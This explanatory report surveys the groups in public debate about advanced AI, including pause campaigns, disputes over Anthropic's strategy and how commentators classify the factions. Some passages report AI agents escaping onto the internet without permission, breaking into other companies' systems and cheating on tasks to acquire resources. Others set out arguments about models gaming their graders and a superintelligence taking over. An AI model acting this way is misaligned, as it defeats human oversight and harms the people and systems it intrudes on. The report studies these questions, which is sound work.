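# Who takes part in public debate about advanced AI and how their agendas differ

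## The main groups and how they have been classified

People who debate advanced AI in public disagree about how fast companies should build it, who should control it and which of its dangers governments should deal with first. Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, and the more capable successors their makers aim to build. The debate took place mainly in universities, on blogs and on mailing lists until the early 2020s, and reached a wide public after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for at least six months. Over 30,000 people signed it. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) recounts that other researchers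 who also worked on the social risks of AI objected strongly, because they thought the signatories gave speculative dangers too much attention and disregarded harms the industry was already causing.

That quarrel left an impression of two sides. At least eight groups now take part, and they overlap.

### Who takes part

Catastrophe-focused commentators are writers and campaigners whose main concern is that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity, which they call an existential risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best known of them, responded to the 2023 letter with an article in *Time* arguing that a pause was not enough and that the world should shut down AI development. These commentators address the public and governments, since only states could enforce a halt.

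Developers are the companies that build and sell the most capable models, including OpenAI under Sam Altman, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their leaders hope for large scientific and economic gains, and several also say publicly that the technology could be disastrous. They speak to customers, legislators and investors at the same time. Investors do not seem to mind these warnings. Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, reported that the prospect of an AI apocalypse was "surprisingly bullish", meaning a reason to buy.

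Technical researchers study how AI systems work, how they fail and how to make them safe. They work in companies, universities and non-profits, and write mainly for one another and for engineers who could adopt their methods. Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make current models possible, is a senior member of this group. These researchers typically worry that developers are building AI systems faster than anyone is learning to control them.

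Institution builders are the officials, legislators and policy specialists who set up laws, agencies, standards and international agreements for AI. Alex Bores, for example, wrote New York's RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of the most capable models. According to Gage's *The AI Factions*, he later lost a congressional primary in which supporters and opponents of AI regulation both spent heavily. Institution builders fear that companies will keep policing themselves, and they address other lawmakers, civil servants and the companies they hope to regulate.

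Critics of present harms put bias, labour, surveillance and corporate power ahead of speculative future risks. Outsiders often call them the AI ethics community. Timnit Gebru, a leading figure in the group, researched bias in AI systems at Google until the company dismissed her in 2020. These critics usually address regulators, journalists and other scholars.

Accelerationists believe that faster AI development is good and that most regulation of it is harmful. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen popularized this view in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". Accelerationists argue that slower development means fewer lives saved and fewer discoveries made. They also suspect that talk of safety serves regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape the rules to their own advantage. They direct their arguments at company founders and, since 2025, the White House.

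Sceptics doubt that AI will soon become superintelligent or transform society abruptly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University consider AI a transformative but "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet. They worry that policymakers will plan for an imagined superintelligence and neglect current problems. They write for policymakers and general readers.

Populist opponents are activists and politicians of left and right who oppose the power of AI companies over jobs, families, communities and land. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) describes two of them. Kristen Gonzalez, a progressive state senator in New York, has called for a three-year halt to new data centres. Amy Kremer, a veteran of the conservative Tea Party movement, chairs Humans First, which protests against data centres. Both address voters, and both have trouble with nominal allies.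 Gonzalez wants more than her own party's governor has granted, and people close to the Trump administration told Axios that Humans First has no influence there. In Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies gave a reason for the strain on the right. He said the president's main adviser on AI represents technology companies whose interests conflict with those of the president's voters.

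### Agenda, motive and audience

An agenda is what a group wants done and in what order of priority. A motive is why someone wants it, which may differ from the reason they give. An audience is the people a speaker hopes to influence. Observers of the AI debate often confuse these, and the case of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, shows the problems that causes.

In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the risks of powerful AI. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) recommends it more for its remedies than for its warnings. *Behind the Curtain* (Axios, 2026) quotes its prediction that, if progress stays exponential, AI will be "better than humans at essentially everything" within a few years. In a television interview that September, Amodei said, "We need to slow down" (CBS News, *Anthropic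 CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026) reports that in the same month Anthropic was preparing to list its shares at a valuation of about $2 trillion, while Altman called a listing of OpenAI "ill-advised".

Amodei wants both a slower industry and a well-funded Anthropic. His defenders see no contradiction, because they think only a company at the frontier can do the necessary safety research on the strongest models, set standards that rivals feel pressed to match, and warn credibly of danger.

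*'Panic-inducing': Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026) describes a letter of 5 October from Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio. Moreno asked how Amodei could invite Americans to put their savings into Anthropic while telling the same people that what it makes might end in "their extinction". He cited Amodei's own estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and urged him to talk about national security instead.

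Anthropic's prospectus then contained both messages. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, and they began trading on 19 November. *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity.”* (Direct Message News, 2026) points out that the prospectus included the warning because securities law obliges a company to tell buyers what could go wrong. The warning is therefore weak evidence of what Amodei believes, since a company whose managers thought the risk tiny might still include it on its lawyers' advice.

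Commentators working from the same public record disagree completely about Amodei's motives. Moreno wrote that Amodei's instinct was "to wreak havoc" on public discussion. Nate Soares, a catastrophe-focused commentator, thinks Amodei says too little. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Soares complains that Amodei changed the subject when the interviewer Anderson Cooper asked whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, reads Amodei's essay as an attempt to present its author as the reasonable man between two extremes. Bristow and colleagues list the business benefits of talk of extinction for a technology company: it makes the product sound powerful, helps with recruitment and investment, gives executives influence over regulation and draws attention away from copyright and surveillance. But a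 company would gain these benefits whether its chief executive was frightened or merely shrewd, so the benefits alone cannot show which he is.

### How others have drawn the map

Journalists, academics and campaigners have all published classifications of the debate, and each has sorted by something different.

One of the earliest classifications, Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023), came out in the same month as the pause letter. It sorts groups by the harm they fear: killer robots, job loss, bias, privacy and national security. It also roughly orders them by how fast they want development to go, from researchers who want to race ahead to people who would stop indefinitely. Because the main grouping is by fear, accelerationists and sceptics appear only in passing, and the heads of the largest companies appear mainly as people who had not signed the letter. People who share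 a fear can also make different demands. Yudkowsky contemplated air strikes on rogue data centres, while one of Semafor's two reporters, who also wanted protection against a loss of control, favoured massive public spending on research into containing AI and thought that halting development would amount to halting technological progress. The other reporter blamed wealthy donors to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good, for crowding out attention to underpaid data workers and stolen artwork. The article openly labelled the reporters' opposing views as opinion.

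A *Washington Post* guide, reprinted by ITPro Today as *Doomsday to Utopia*, followed in April 2023. It added financial incentives to ideology as a way to distinguish the factions, and acknowledged that the subgroups were fluid and that insiders disagreed even on basic definitions.

In *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (September 2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders sort the camps by their vocabulary. They distinguish doomsayers, who speak of safety; reformers, who speak of ethics and integrity; and warriors, who speak of security and competition with China. They say openly that they agree with the reformers and want a publicly run AI project to compete with the companies. Their labels also reflect this preference, since few people would call themselves doomsayers. The scheme fits developers less well. Sam Altman's vocabulary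 alone would put him in two factions. The essay places him among the warriors because he asked for rules against criminals and terrorists, but a few months earlier he had signed a public statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

*As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Sanders and Schneier, March 2026) uses a different method from the same two authors' earlier work, describing alignments within the American electorate. It argues that a December 2025 presidential order against state AI laws made those alignments clearer.

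In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen sorts the groups by community. To count as a tribe, people must see AI as more than a product or a day job, share core beliefs about it, feel some camaraderie and have common infrastructure such as conferences, funders or online forums. His main tribes are AI safety, which he shows is deeply split over Anthropic; an ethics and bias camp that has merged into a wider anti-AI left; the accelerationists, whose outlook was taken up by a "Tech Right" around President Trump; and Trump's populist base. Justen discloses that he works at the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. Its funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is a major player in his account. He leaves out Narayanan and Kapoor's readers because they hold no conferences and do no lobbying, and academic computer scientists because they lack a shared passion about AI's future. He also leaves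 out China hawks because they do not form a coherent group, since nearly everyone in Washington invokes beating China, often to support contradictory policies. These reasons are candid, but they bias his classification towards opinions that somebody has paid to organise.

Kate Gage, who directs the Higher Ground Institute, classifies the groups by political alliance. *The AI factions* (Gage 2026), updated three days after the November midterm elections, names six: the Tech Right, AI Safety, AI Ethics, AI Populists, MAGA Populists and Pragmatists. Gage measures their electoral activity by tracking which factions funded super PACs and what the spending achieved. Super PACs are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. By that measure, only three of the six factions were active in 2026. In the September edition, Gage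 had added that AI Populists start from the question of who has power, whereas the other factions differ over what AI is. She also listed words whose meaning varies by faction. "Safety" means preventing extinction to one, preventing discrimination to another and protecting children to a third, while the Tech Right takes it as a cover for regulatory capture.

The three schemes that sort people agree closely on only two of the eight groups, catastrophe-focused commentators and critics of present harms.

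| Group | Schneier and Sanders, 2023 | Justen | Gage, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe-focused commentators | Doomsayers | AI safety | AI Safety |
| Developers | Altman and Mark Zuckerberg among the warriors | No tribe of their own; Anthropic divides AI safety | OpenAI's president funds the Tech Right, Anthropic funds AI Safety |
| Technical researchers | Bengio among the doomsayers | Some in AI safety; academics outside the tribes | No faction of that name |
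| Institution builders | None | None | Pragmatists, who shape the text of bills |
| Critics of present harms | Reformers | Ethics and bias | AI Ethics |
| Accelerationists | A brief mention among the warriors | Effective accelerationism, then the Tech Right | Tech Right |
| Sceptics | None | Outside the tribes | No faction of that name |
| Populist opponents | None | Trump's populist base and part of the anti-AI left | AI Populists and MAGA Populists |

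Classifications listed no populist factions in 2023 and two by 2026. Part of that change comes from choices about how to classify the groups, but much of it is real, because data centres had become a local grievance in the meantime.

### The case against sorting people

Bristow and colleagues object to classifications that divide the debate into two camps. They describe the stereotypes of "Ethics" and "Alignment" at length in order to challenge them, but still find some real differences. The deepest is how probable each side thinks it is that there will be AI agents nobody can control, because this affects their views on urgency, fair shares of funding and even the other side's good faith. They also differ in values, with one side leaning towards protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, and the other towards protecting those who already carry the heaviest burdens.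 Yet both believe that technology companies seldom take their responsibilities seriously, and they support many of the same policies. Opinions also vary on many other questions, such as whether intelligence is measurable or whether open-source models are dangerous, and people combine their answers in ways that fit neither stereotype.

They also claim, drawing on research on political conflict, that sorting can itself create hostility. When opinions bundle into exclusive groups, people with mixed views become rarer, stereotypes form more easily and fewer members of one group can vouch for the other. The argument is plausible, but they did not measure this effect among people who work on AI. Their evidence from the field is indirect. They withheld some references, and the names of everyone who commented on the draft, because the topic was so sensitive. They also acknowledge that some critics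 reject bridge-building outright and deny that there is value on both sides.

Although Justen writes about tribes, he ends close to their position and advises readers to stop seeing the debate in terms of tribes. Classification is still useful for narrower purposes. It can help readers notice that two speakers who both demand "accountability" may want different things, such as tests of models or antitrust suits. It also helps to explain coalitions that readers would not expect from party labels. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws. The moratorium was a form of federal preemption, in which a national law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. Steve Bannon, the populist and former Trump adviser, and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders had both opposed it.

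Such labels describe positions better than they describe people. Paul Christiano posted prolifically on LessWrong, the web forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's writing, and was a leading developer of a widely used method for training models on human preferences. He was head of safety at a US government AI centre when Justen wrote. He has moved among catastrophe-focused writers, technical researchers and institution builders without obviously changing his mind.

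### What each kind of evidence can show

Public statements show what a group wants others to hear. Surveys give a closer measure of belief, provided that the people who answer resemble those who do not, and debate transcripts show which claims a speaker will defend when challenged. Co-authorship records show who works together, but not whether they agree, and interviews add people's reasons for joining, as they remember them. Spending shows priorities, because money spent on one aim can't be spent on another, but it can be traced only where the law requires disclosure. Build American AI, a pro-industry non-profit group, holds roughly $50 million and names no donors, according to Gage. Experiments and polls measure what an audience takes in, whatever the speaker intended. Motives always have to be inferred, and the inference is firmer when someone has given something up for a stated belief.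 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", gave better evidence of sincerity than a colleague who voices the same fear and stays, though people leave jobs for more than one reason.

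## What people who fear an AI catastrophe ask for

### Where the movement came from

The people who now ask governments to stop AI development come from a community that once wanted to speed it up. In the mid-1990s, transhumanists, who hope technology will let people overcome their biological limits, discussed machine intelligence on a mailing list called Extropians. Many looked forward to the Singularity, when machines smarter than people would take over scientific progress. Yudkowsky joined the list as a teenager. In a post from around 1998 that Justen quotes, he wrote that the Singularity would solve humanity's problems and that getting there fast was "the Interim Meaning of Life".

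He grew worried over the next few years as he tried to work out how to make such a machine benevolent. In 2001 he published a technical plan, *Creating Friendly AI*, but he never found a solution that satisfied him. Many prominent safety researchers say his later writings drew them into the field, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, another member of the list, gave the best-known illustration of the fear, in which a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything within reach into paperclips, including people.

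The same circle helped start the industry it now opposes. At a party in 2010, Yudkowsky introduced Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two founders of DeepMind, to Peter Thiel, who invested in the company within weeks. Elon Musk and Sam Altman founded OpenAI in 2015. According to Justen, they wanted to keep Hassabis from creating an "AGI dictatorship". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly anything a person can.

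Effective altruists took up the cause slowly. Their movement began among Oxford philosophers and first focused on extreme poverty. Its thinkers then gave more weight to people who do not exist yet, and if those people count, extinction would be a far greater loss than the deaths of everyone now alive. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the foundation later called Open Philanthropy, published a cutting critique of Yudkowsky's institute. By 2016 the foundation had made advanced AI an official area for grants. In 2023 Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another scientist whose work underlies current AI, lent the cause their authority. Many of the movement's members now also campaign about mass unemployment and the concentration of power.

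### The argument for expecting disaster

Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) publishes the standard version of the argument, *The Problem* (2024), which Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) reposted on LessWrong. *The Problem* predicts human extinction if researchers use anything like today's methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people at everything, including science, business and war.

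They start from the claim that progress will not stop at the human level. In about a year, programs that played the board game Go went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. AlphaGo Zero, which began with no knowledge of the game, surpassed all human players within three days. MIRI's researchers expect something similar in other fields. If AI systems learn to do AI research, each generation could help build the next, and their capabilities could grow faster than people learn to understand and control them.

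Unlike Go, however, most of human life has no fixed rules or instant score. Sceptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor add that organisations adopt new technology slowly, which would give society time to adjust. Catastrophe-focused commentators reply that people have repeatedly underestimated the speed of change. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, contrasts the chatbots of 2024 with the AI that proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, in 2026. His example is strong evidence against the prediction that AI research would stall, but weaker evidence about factories, hospitals and armies, because a computer can check a proof quickly, just as it can score a game of Go.

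The next step in the argument is that developers cannot be sure what a very capable system would try to do. They train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than by writing goals into it, and nobody can yet reliably work out its goals from those numbers. A model whose goal is to help its users and one whose only goal is high scores would behave alike in training as long as the graders notice everything, but differently once they could get a high score in a way the graders had not foreseen. MIRI's researchers also expect advanced systems to pursue goals persistently, since long and difficult tasks require it.

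Critics answer that current models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing and mostly do what people ask, so ordinary engineering may be enough to keep later models under control. Some also distrust the evidence of misbehaviour. *Transformer* describes a paper that compares research on "scheming" AI with the ape-language research of 50 years ago, when hopeful scientists read too much into the animals' gestures. The paper warns that scientists who already fear rogue AI may make the same mistake.

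Events in the summer of 2026 partly answered that criticism. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents inside OpenAI got onto the internet without permission and, in July, broke into other companies' systems. The agents were cooperating to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. Nobody had staged this as a demonstration, and pursuing scores by unintended means is what one would expect if the argument were right. But agents can cheat on a test without having any lasting wish to displace humanity. *One Year Closer* also repeats the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of the agents as successive AI "civilizations", which is an interpretation of what happened.

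MIRI's researchers conclude that a serious failure may allow no second try. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and if nobody can switch the system off, so a superintelligence could destroy people without hating them. In his 2023 essay in TIME, Yudkowsky pointed out that laboratories will already make proteins from emailed DNA sequences, which would give a system confined to computers a way to act on the physical world. He argued that people could not learn from this failure, as engineers normally do, because they would be dead.

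Many technical researchers think this leaves out the practice that developers will get first. They can find and fix failures in weaker systems, and use each generation of AI to test and guard the next. Yudkowsky replies that controlling a system able to take over will still be a first attempt. A weak system cannot take over, so its makers never observe what it would do if it could, and methods that worked on it may fail on the first system that can. Neither side can settle this by experiment in advance, and the question divides even people who are equally frightened. Yudkowsky considers extinction the obvious outcome of building superintelligence under present conditions. Hinton has said he would tell governments there is a 10% chance of it within 20 years, though in 2024 he put his own estimate above 50%.

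### From a six-month pause to a global slowdown

In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published that March, the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months that was "public and verifiable" and covered "all key actors". If the laboratories did not agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules for independent auditors to check. The institute also wanted a new regulator, tracking of large computing facilities, liability for harm and public money for safety research. It admitted in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that all this work would take longer than six months, but the pause would start the process.

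The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 early signatories, including Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Two of these signatories, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, ran AI companies. Pranksters added some false names before the institute tightened its checks. The total eventually reached 31,810, but no leading laboratory paused.

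Yudkowsky thought a six-month moratorium was better than none, but refused to sign the open letter calling for one. In a *TIME* essay published on 29 March 2023, he called on states to impose an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model, lower the cap as algorithms improved, and track every specialised chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a large computing cluster, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

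Many readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. In notes he added over the next two days, Yudkowsky said that he opposed the first use of nuclear weapons and had meant that states should not let a nuclear power's threats deter them from a conventional strike. He defended states' lawful use of force to enforce laws and treaties, which he distinguished from violence by individuals. He also conceded that attacking a country for breaking a treaty it never signed would be extraordinary, though he cited Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor as a precedent. A reporter raised the essay at a White House briefing, but no government adopted the proposal, and Yudkowsky had not expected one to.

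In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published its *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks" such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center wanted to make it easier for experts to voice their most serious fears in public, and it succeeded. Altman, Hassabis, Amodei, Hinton and Bengio all signed. The statement isn't addressed to anyone. Because it also proposes no remedy, the head of an AI company could sign it alongside people who wanted to close his company. Later campaigners, including MIRI, cite it as proof that their fear is respectable.

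In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which makes the case for a worldwide halt to general readers. It immediately became a bestseller, and its admirers ranged from the actor Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon. Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman, held up a copy in Congress the following January.

A month after the book, the Future of Life Institute issued a second demand, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would be lifted only once there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and keep control, and "strong public buy-in". It does not specify who would decide whether scientists agree. The statement is not addressed to anyone in particular, but only governments could enforce a prohibition. It leaves existing AI products alone, unlike Yudkowsky's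 plan, and sets no time limit, unlike the pause letter.

Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, Bannon and Hinton among the first signatories. In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety counted five Nobel laureates. The institute's published total is 71,390 signatures on the statement's own site but 134,015 on its general page of open letters. Governments have not enacted the ban, and campaigners were still pressing for it a year later. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act before another "warning shot".

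Several new demands followed in 2026, from a wider range of people. In March the Future of Life Institute joined trade unions, church groups and family organisations in endorsing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which asks that humans stay in charge of AI. Its endorsers include the American Federation of Teachers and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. In July staff of the AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but made no commitment to use them. The list of signatories grew from 1,134 on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) to 1,171, and includes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

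In September Amodei called for a slowdown, as Daily Sabah's *AI leaders call to slow development amid fears for humanity's future* (2026) reported. His call gave campaigners the new argument that governments had less reason to refuse a slowdown if even the companies wanted one. World leaders raised the subject at the United Nations later that month. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed their words on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but said the situation was urgent enough to require practical solutions. In October some 400 scientists asked for an international body to oversee the most powerful models, according to Amprazis (2026), in *Συναγερμός από 400 κορυφαίους επιστήμονες*.

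The campaign with the largest potential audience is Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, which began collecting signatures in autumn 2026. Its first signatories are video makers, including the engineer Mark Rober, with more than 300 million subscribers between them. Its statement calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The organisers want the United States, China and other major countries to slow down together under an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. They also want governments to track AI chips as they track nuclear materials. The Center for AI Safety plans to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

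The signatories endorsed the same sentence for different reasons. One signed because of the July break-ins, another to protect the environment and a third to fight misinformation. Campaigners have gained supporters since 2023 partly by making their requests less specific. The signatures therefore show broad unease about the speed of AI development, but they are poor evidence of how many people expect extinction or would accept the measures Yudkowsky thinks a real halt requires.

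### Halting development or steering it

Most people in the movement would welcome a worldwide pause that governments could enforce. They disagree about what to do without one, and most of that debate is about Anthropic.

Seven senior OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, reportedly because they did not trust OpenAI's leaders to take safety seriously. People who want to steer AI from inside companies and governments regard it as the cautious competitor the world needs. The company also has close ties to effective altruism. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, and joined the staff in January 2025. Joe Carlsmith, who had led research at Open Philanthropy on the risks of advanced AI, followed that November. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) said he would help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's model.

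In autumn 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander defended this position in a post called "Against SURA". He used SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", to mean the view that companies, employees and countries that understand the danger must stop at once, even if their rivals carry on. He wants a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but doubts that it will happen. He thinks the world will probably have to fall back on Plan C, in which the most careful companies stay ahead and use their lead to make their systems safe. He argues that Plan C fails if careful people resign and careful companies close, because that leaves the race to people who worry less.

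In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) grants what he calls Alexander's best point, that a global pause may well fail and the world needs something to fall back on. But he denies that the pause and the fallback compete as much as Alexander thinks. He argues that a researcher who resigns and explains why may help bring about a pause and also make the remaining companies more careful. He also thinks people need a very good reason to go on building something that might kill everyone.

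Buterin objects to Plan C on moral and political grounds. He compares it with the openly nationalist argument that America should win the race so that it can dictate terms to everyone else. Plan C has a gentler tone, he writes, but both plans assume that "we are the good guys" and should therefore get the dangerous technology first. A defender of Anthropic could answer that it matters a great deal what the winner does with the lead, but that answer only works if outsiders can hold the winner to its promises.

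The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving believes that Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) prefers a version in which one leading company announces that it has stopped work on more capable models, moves the staff to safety research and products, and invites its rivals to follow. If they do not, it starts training again. The company loses some time but keeps its people, which removes much of Alexander's worry that stopping would let reckless companies take the lead. Whether rivals would respond is unknown, since no leading company has tried it.

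In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), the pseudonymous critic CA23 infers from the company's behaviour that it plans to race to the most capable AI it can control, pause there for safety research, and then gamble on a decisive act that secures the future. CA23 credits Anthropic with improving some of its competitors' safety practices, and accepts that the strategy might be the best available if the risk of losing control is negligible. But CA23 expects Anthropic's lead over its competitors to be less than a month. If that is right, the pause on which the strategy depends would be too short to solve any problem that has resisted years of work.

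Soares does not claim to know whether it is moral to build superintelligence in the hope of doing it more safely than others. He argues that a company that makes this choice takes on a greater duty to change the circumstances that forced it. By this standard, Anthropic's lobbying matters as much as its research. In October 2026, a draft federal AI safety bill that the company had shared with congressional offices leaked to the press. Mowshowitz had doubted that the draft was better than no law, because it would have overridden so much state law. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal affairs team. Cimino said the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas on pacing were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz answered that people treat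 a circulated bill as a statement of what its drafters are asking for.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the company possibly the best of the alternatives and still not good enough. If careful management and hard work can make superintelligence safe, Anthropic looks like a good bet. If the problem is much harder than that, a careful company racing to build superintelligence will end up with the same result as a careless one. Opinions of Anthropic therefore depend largely on how hard people think superintelligence is to control, and new revelations about the company's conduct tend to change few minds.

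### What they say drives them, and what critics suspect

Commentators who fear an AI catastrophe say they want people to live. In his essay, Yudkowsky quotes an email from his partner about a little girl losing her first tooth, and he writes of the grief of thinking that a daughter will not get to grow up. Effective altruists talk more often about the generations who would never be born.

Some critics see AI safety as an ideology that resembles a religion. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models work internally, told *Transformer* that academics long regarded the field with the suspicion they would feel towards "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Many of its members live, work and socialise together in the San Francisco Bay Area or London, and many publish outside the usual academic venues. These conditions favour groupthink, but they are weak evidence about members'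 sincerity, and the scientists who drew the comparison with ape research accept that most safety researchers are genuinely concerned. Hinton and Bengio also came to fear a catastrophe after long careers in mainstream science.

Others suspect that people who warn of an AI catastrophe want status. That explains the early years poorly, because most academics then considered the subject "very fringe", in the words of the AI professor David Krueger. It is more plausible now that applications to MATS, a programme that trains newcomers to safety research, have risen about twentyfold in three years and the programme is nearly as hard to get into as Harvard.

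A small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism pays for much of the field, and *Transformer* gets most of its funding from one of them, Coefficient Giving. An organisation that depends on such donors has a reason to keep stressing the danger. But the foundation's leaders began as sceptics and funded this work only after they changed their minds. Not all of the money favours the people who want a halt, either. Dustin Moskovitz, the foundation's main donor, was a major early investor in Anthropic, and his family's stake was worth more than $500 million when Justen wrote. Justen reports that the family moved it into a separate non-profit vehicle in early 2025.

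Suspicion of the pause letter centred on Musk, who had left OpenAI in 2018 after failing to take control of it. Commenters on *FLI open letter* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) discussed a *Forbes* article suggesting that he wanted rivals to stop while he caught up, and noted that his foundation was the institute's main funder. One of them later added that Musk had incorporated a new AI company on 9 March, before the letter appeared. The commenter who raised the theory gave it a probability of about 20% and signed anyway. The institute replied that signatories other than the experts it had consulted played no part in the drafting and learned of the letter only when asked to sign. Musk may well have had a commercial motive, but that would explain only one signature among thousands. The institute also rejected the charge that its warnings distract from present harms, and said that it had supported laws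 against those harms.

Critics of the steering wing suspect it of self-justification rather than simple greed. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026) argues that Anthropic's belief in its commitment to safety gives it licence to pursue its business aggressively, and even to challenge the US government. On this account, its leaders need not be lying about the danger. People who sincerely believe the world is safer when they win will easily justify whatever helps them win, and outsiders will struggle to tell their conviction from ambition.

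## What AI companies and their investors ask for

### Why companies founded in fear of AI build it

The belief that the world is safer if the right people build advanced AI first is older than Anthropic. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, told an interviewer the next year that AI was his "number one risk for this century". In 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. OpenAI began that year as a non-profit, and in its 2018 charter it promised to stop competing with and start helping any other careful project that came close to building AGI first.

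Anthropic's founders later reasoned about OpenAI much as OpenAI's founders had reasoned about Google. Both groups thought that if somebody was going to build a dangerous technology anyway, people who took the danger seriously had a reason to build it first. But every new company gives the others another rival to fear, so acting on this reasoning helps create the race that the founders expected. Training the best models also costs far more than donors will give, so OpenAI set up a profit-making arm in 2019 and took $1 billion from Microsoft, and Anthropic raised billions from Amazon and Google. Investors expect revenue, which depends on a competitive model, so founders can feel pressure to keep racing even if they are as afraid of the technology as before.

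Amodei gives his own reasons for building AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He thinks refusing to build it would deprive people of those cures or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic's answer is a "race to the top", in which a company proves that careful development can succeed commercially and rivals have to compete on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published that November, he argues that the size of the risk isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll but depends on what builders and governments choose to do, which is also why he wants to be one of the builders.

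### From licences to preemption and back

The AI industry never had a common position on licensing. Altman made the best-known early request in May 2023, when he recommended to a US Senate subcommittee an agency that would license the most capable models and take licences away from developers who broke safety standards. The same month, Microsoft proposed licensing large AI data centres as well as models. Google preferred to leave regulation to existing agencies, with technical guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In July Amodei asked senators for tighter security around the chip supply, compulsory tests and audits of new models, and public money for the science of measuring them. Meta released its Llama 2 model that month with open weights, so anyone could download and run it.

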